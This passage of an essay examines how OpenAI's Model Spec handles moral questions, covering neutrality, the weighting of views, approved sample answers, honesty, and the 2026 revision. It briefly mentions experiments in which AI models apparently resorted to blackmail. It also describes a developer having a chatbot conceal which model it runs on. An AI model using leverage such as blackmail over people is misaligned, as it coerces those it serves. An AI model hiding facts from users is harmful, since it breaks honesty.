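- **Fundamental human rights violations**, such as genocide and slavery: "clearly state these are wrong".

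The model should also answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". So it should presumably say that torturing a child for fun is wrong, but describe the debate about eating meat without taking a side.

This list puts moral questions in their own category, which is sensible for a company that wants to avoid metaethics. But OpenAI's rule against flattery uses only two categories. On "objective" questions, the factual parts of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. On "subjective" ones, the model can explain its interpretation and assumptions. OpenAI doesn't say which category moral questions belong to. A realist would call them objective, while a relativist who ties moral truth to each user's standpoint would want the model's answer about meat to depend on who is asking.

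### How much space each view gets

A model that only reports disagreement still has to decide how much to say about each view. OpenAI wants it to present the strongest arguments for each one, and to say more about views that have wider acceptance and stronger evidence.

Suppose a model writes 500 words of arguments about eating meat and divides them only by how widely each side is accepted. Among the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey, 47% thought eating meat permissible and about 40% did not, so the defence of eating meat would get about 270 words and the case against it about 230. In a country where nine in ten people think eating meat is fine, the split would be 450 to 50. Both answers are neutral by some standard, but they would leave users with very different impressions. The company doesn't say whose acceptance counts, so the relativist's question of whose standpoint to use arises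 even for a model with no moral view of its own.

Weighing moral views by their evidential support could correct for their popularity, but the evidence in ethics consists largely of arguments and judgments about cases, and somebody has to decide how good those are. In a society that accepted slavery, a model that weighed views only by how widely they were accepted would have devoted most of its answer to the views of slavery's defenders. OpenAI's explicit exception prevents this for slavery, but it doesn't cover wrongs that the company hasn't recognised yet.

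### Permissions and condemnations

The sample conversations include more moral verdicts than the default of neutrality might suggest. The table shows replies that OpenAI approves and OpenAI's instruction for the question about slavery.

| Question | Approved answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Should slavery be legal? | That it is wrong | Condemns |
| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | "Yes, of course they should!" | Permits |
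| Is it OK to celebrate Independence Day? | "Absolutely!" | Permits |
| Would it be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war? | "Yes" | Permits |
| Is it okay that a user likes to read erotica with his wife? | Yes, if both are comfortable with it | Permits |
| Is it better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder? | Advantages of each | None |
| Should the wealthy pay more tax? | Arguments on each side | None |

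Most of the verdicts are that the conduct is permissible. Such a verdict is as much a moral claim as a condemnation is, and it can be just as false. But users who are told that their conduct is fine rarely complain that a model is preaching, so a company that wants to avoid sounding moralistic may allow these verdicts more readily than condemnations.

The question about dogs is the closest to the question about meat. OpenAI rejects a reply that cites animal welfare and calls adoption "often considered the better choice." It says the reply's "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people with valid reasons for going to a breeder. Those reasons may well be valid, but someone had to judge that they were, and a philosopher who thinks breeding dogs is wrong while shelters are full would disagree.

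The samples could also lead a model to answer the same question differently depending on its wording. If a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, the model should survey perspectives, under the rule for moral questions. If she asks whether it is OK to have a burger at a barbecue, the question resembles the one about Independence Day, which the company labels a request for reassurance, and "Absolutely!" seems the natural reply. Such a model would not be robust by Lazar's standard, because the change in wording makes no moral difference.

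An error theorist would object to different parts of the table. Error theorists like Streumer and Wodak would accept the words "there's nothing wrong with it" in the approved reply about erotica, because they would accept them about anything, but they could not accept a flat statement that slavery is wrong.

### Doubt about moral truth or respect for users

OpenAI attributes the model's reticence to respect for users. It says that "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity", and that an AI assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It admits that the policy may be controversial, because the model can stay neutral on things some people consider morally wrong.

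A moral realist can accept respect for users' autonomy as a reason for a model's reticence. Suppose philosophers proved that eating meat is wrong and everyone at the company accepted the proof. Doubt about moral truth would no longer justify reticence on the question, but the model could still leave users to form their own opinions out of respect for their autonomy.

But autonomy can't be the whole explanation, because people also form opinions about the shape of the Earth, and the company wants the model to speak plainly about that. It also wants the model to speak plainly about slavery but hold back on euthanasia. These instructions follow how settled a question is more closely than whether it is factual or moral. Evans and colleagues similarly propose allowing confident statements only on settled questions, but they would also allow a tentative view on the others.

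OpenAI could reply that moral opinions are more personal than opinions about astronomy, or that people need to understand moral truths for themselves. Hills would support the second reply. That reply would justify giving arguments along with a verdict, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the verdict.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) comes closer to a claim about moral truth, saying that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". This could mean that no answer is correct, which realists deny, or that people can't agree on which answer is correct, which nobody disputes. The second reading fits OpenAI's other statements better, because the company would have trouble justifying its instruction on slavery if it thought no moral answer was correct.

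OpenAI also compares ethics with mathematics. It says intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success criteria are objective, but intelligence alone doesn't show which trade-offs to make in ethics. A realist who expects any sufficiently capable reasoner to discover moral truths without being taught them would disagree. OpenAI's claim is compatible with Shafer-Landau's realism, which holds that reasoning also needs intuitions to start from. A quasi-realist would expect the claim to be true.

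The same post gives a political reason for caution. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of OpenAI's samples, the model therefore writes a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the business. OpenAI can't avoid moral judgments altogether, though. It made an easy one when it put slavery, but not euthanasia, on its list of clear wrongs.

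Dozens of employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, and OpenAI reports that they can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. This consensus is weak evidence about morality, although a realist or a constructivist might find it encouraging. People who work for one company and have to approve one document are hardly independent judges. *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI's log of changes, reports that the company also revised "Seek the truth together" in September 2025, partly in response to public input.

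### A model that denies having opinions

By default, OpenAI forbids its models to lie, even with white lies, or to deliberately withhold something that would materially change a person's understanding of the truth. For example, if a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model should not comfort him by saying it is sure she will.

This rule is hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's samples. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, an approved reply begins, "I don't have any opinions on that". If the model's advice on affirmative action is one-sided, this disclaimer could mislead users in the same way as "I have no moral views" in the earlier example about meat. OpenAI also approves a reply that calls the topic complex and outlines both sides. A developer should prefer that reply because it doesn't claim that the model has no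 view.

In another sample, a developer building a product on OpenAI's model has instructed it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model answers "No" to the same question and calls the policy inherently contradictory, and the user may not know why. OpenAI generally allows developers to give such instructions, though it warns that some intentional deception breaks its usage policies. A vegan charity could presumably have the model tell users that eating meat is wrong, and a meat producer could have it tell them that eating meat is acceptable.

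OpenAI calls truthfulness and objectivity "user-level defaults", which developers and users can override, but only by explicit instruction. It doesn't single out moral claims for this treatment. In one of its examples, a developer tells a chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and the chatbot is allowed to reply that it isn't sure. Under the rule proposed by Evans and colleagues, a false statement would count against the system no matter who ordered it. For ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions.

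A user can also ask for one side of a case. The model should argue that Stalin was a good leader if someone requests it, and the approved version includes the millions of deaths and a caveat that his leadership was not necessarily good "in a moral sense". Such an argument need not break an honesty rule, because the user knows she asked for it. Responding is harder when a user demands the model's own opinion. In one sample, a user says he will be punished unless the model picks a side, and the model flips an imaginary coin that lands on "YES". This reply is honest, since nobody would mistake a coin flip for a conviction, but it doesn't help anyone who wants advice.

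### The 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can now take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

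For moral questions, permission to take a side could matter more than the reorganisation. A model can survey the debate about eating meat without having a view, but it needs one to take a side, and choosing at random is no longer acceptable. The developer has to decide which answers to train on and what to reward, which the default of neutrality had partly let her avoid.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could be truthful about what it does by admitting that its advice favors eating less meat. Being truthful about its uncertainty is harder, because nobody can score a model's confidence in moral claims.

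The company also says it wants models to understand and apply human values in unfamiliar situations. LaCroix and Luccioni would welcome the word "values" rather than "ethics", and would ask whose values are meant. A realist would add that human values might be mistaken, as they were when most people accepted slavery.

A new passage in OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz 2026), uses an idea that resembles Railton's fully informed adviser. OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, someone might regret sending an angry email. Railton uses the idea to define what is good for a person, but OpenAI has the model use it only to decide what to bring to the user's attention. OpenAI also forbids the model to treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has made. A model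 that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

If a user is planning a dinner and has said that she hates cruelty to animals, the model could mention how farms raise chickens. It should not order her a vegetarian meal on the assumption that she would want one after reflection. This restriction doesn't depend on whether there are moral facts. A realist who was certain the vegetarian meal was morally better could still think the choice was the user's.

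Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, considers the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added samples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The same is true of some of the 2025 samples, such as the one about whether tall people may play sports, though it does warn against hedging by reflex. A harder case would be whether parents may hit their children as a punishment. Many people defend it and many consider it a violation of children's rights, so a developer can't tell from the examples of slavery and euthanasia which rule applies.

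### Rules, character and truth-seeking

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's five values, which he describes as "deontological principles and rules of action", meaning that they specify what the model must and must not do. He thinks OpenAI's latest revision has widened the contrast. OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, and classed the changes as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz regrets this because he doesn't regard loving humanity as a matter of style.

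Neither approach commits a company to moral realism. A quasi-realist can admire kindness, and an error theorist can want a kind model because he prefers living with one. The choice between them matters more for honesty. A model can follow an instruction to call slavery wrong without being against slavery, much as a clerk can read out a policy she doesn't care about. An expressivist would consider such a statement insincere. If Anthropic succeeds in giving Claude a character opposed to cruelty, Claude's condemnations of torture will come closer to being sincere by the expressivist's standard.

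A company that trains its models for character still treats some moral questions as settled in practice. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic counted blackmail as misconduct, just as OpenAI takes the wrongness of slavery for granted. The two companies may differ more over who should judge the unsettled cases. A company that relies on rules can tell the model when to withhold its opinion, whereas one that relies on character has to trust the model's tact and judgment more and will find it harder to predict what the model will say about meat.

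xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says that it aims for truth-seeking AI. Taken alone, that aim doesn't tell a model how to answer either of the two example questions, because realists and anti-realists disagree about which moral claims, if any, are true. OpenAI put its own instructions under the heading "Seek the truth together", and there the pursuit of truth mostly means leaving the moral verdict to the user.
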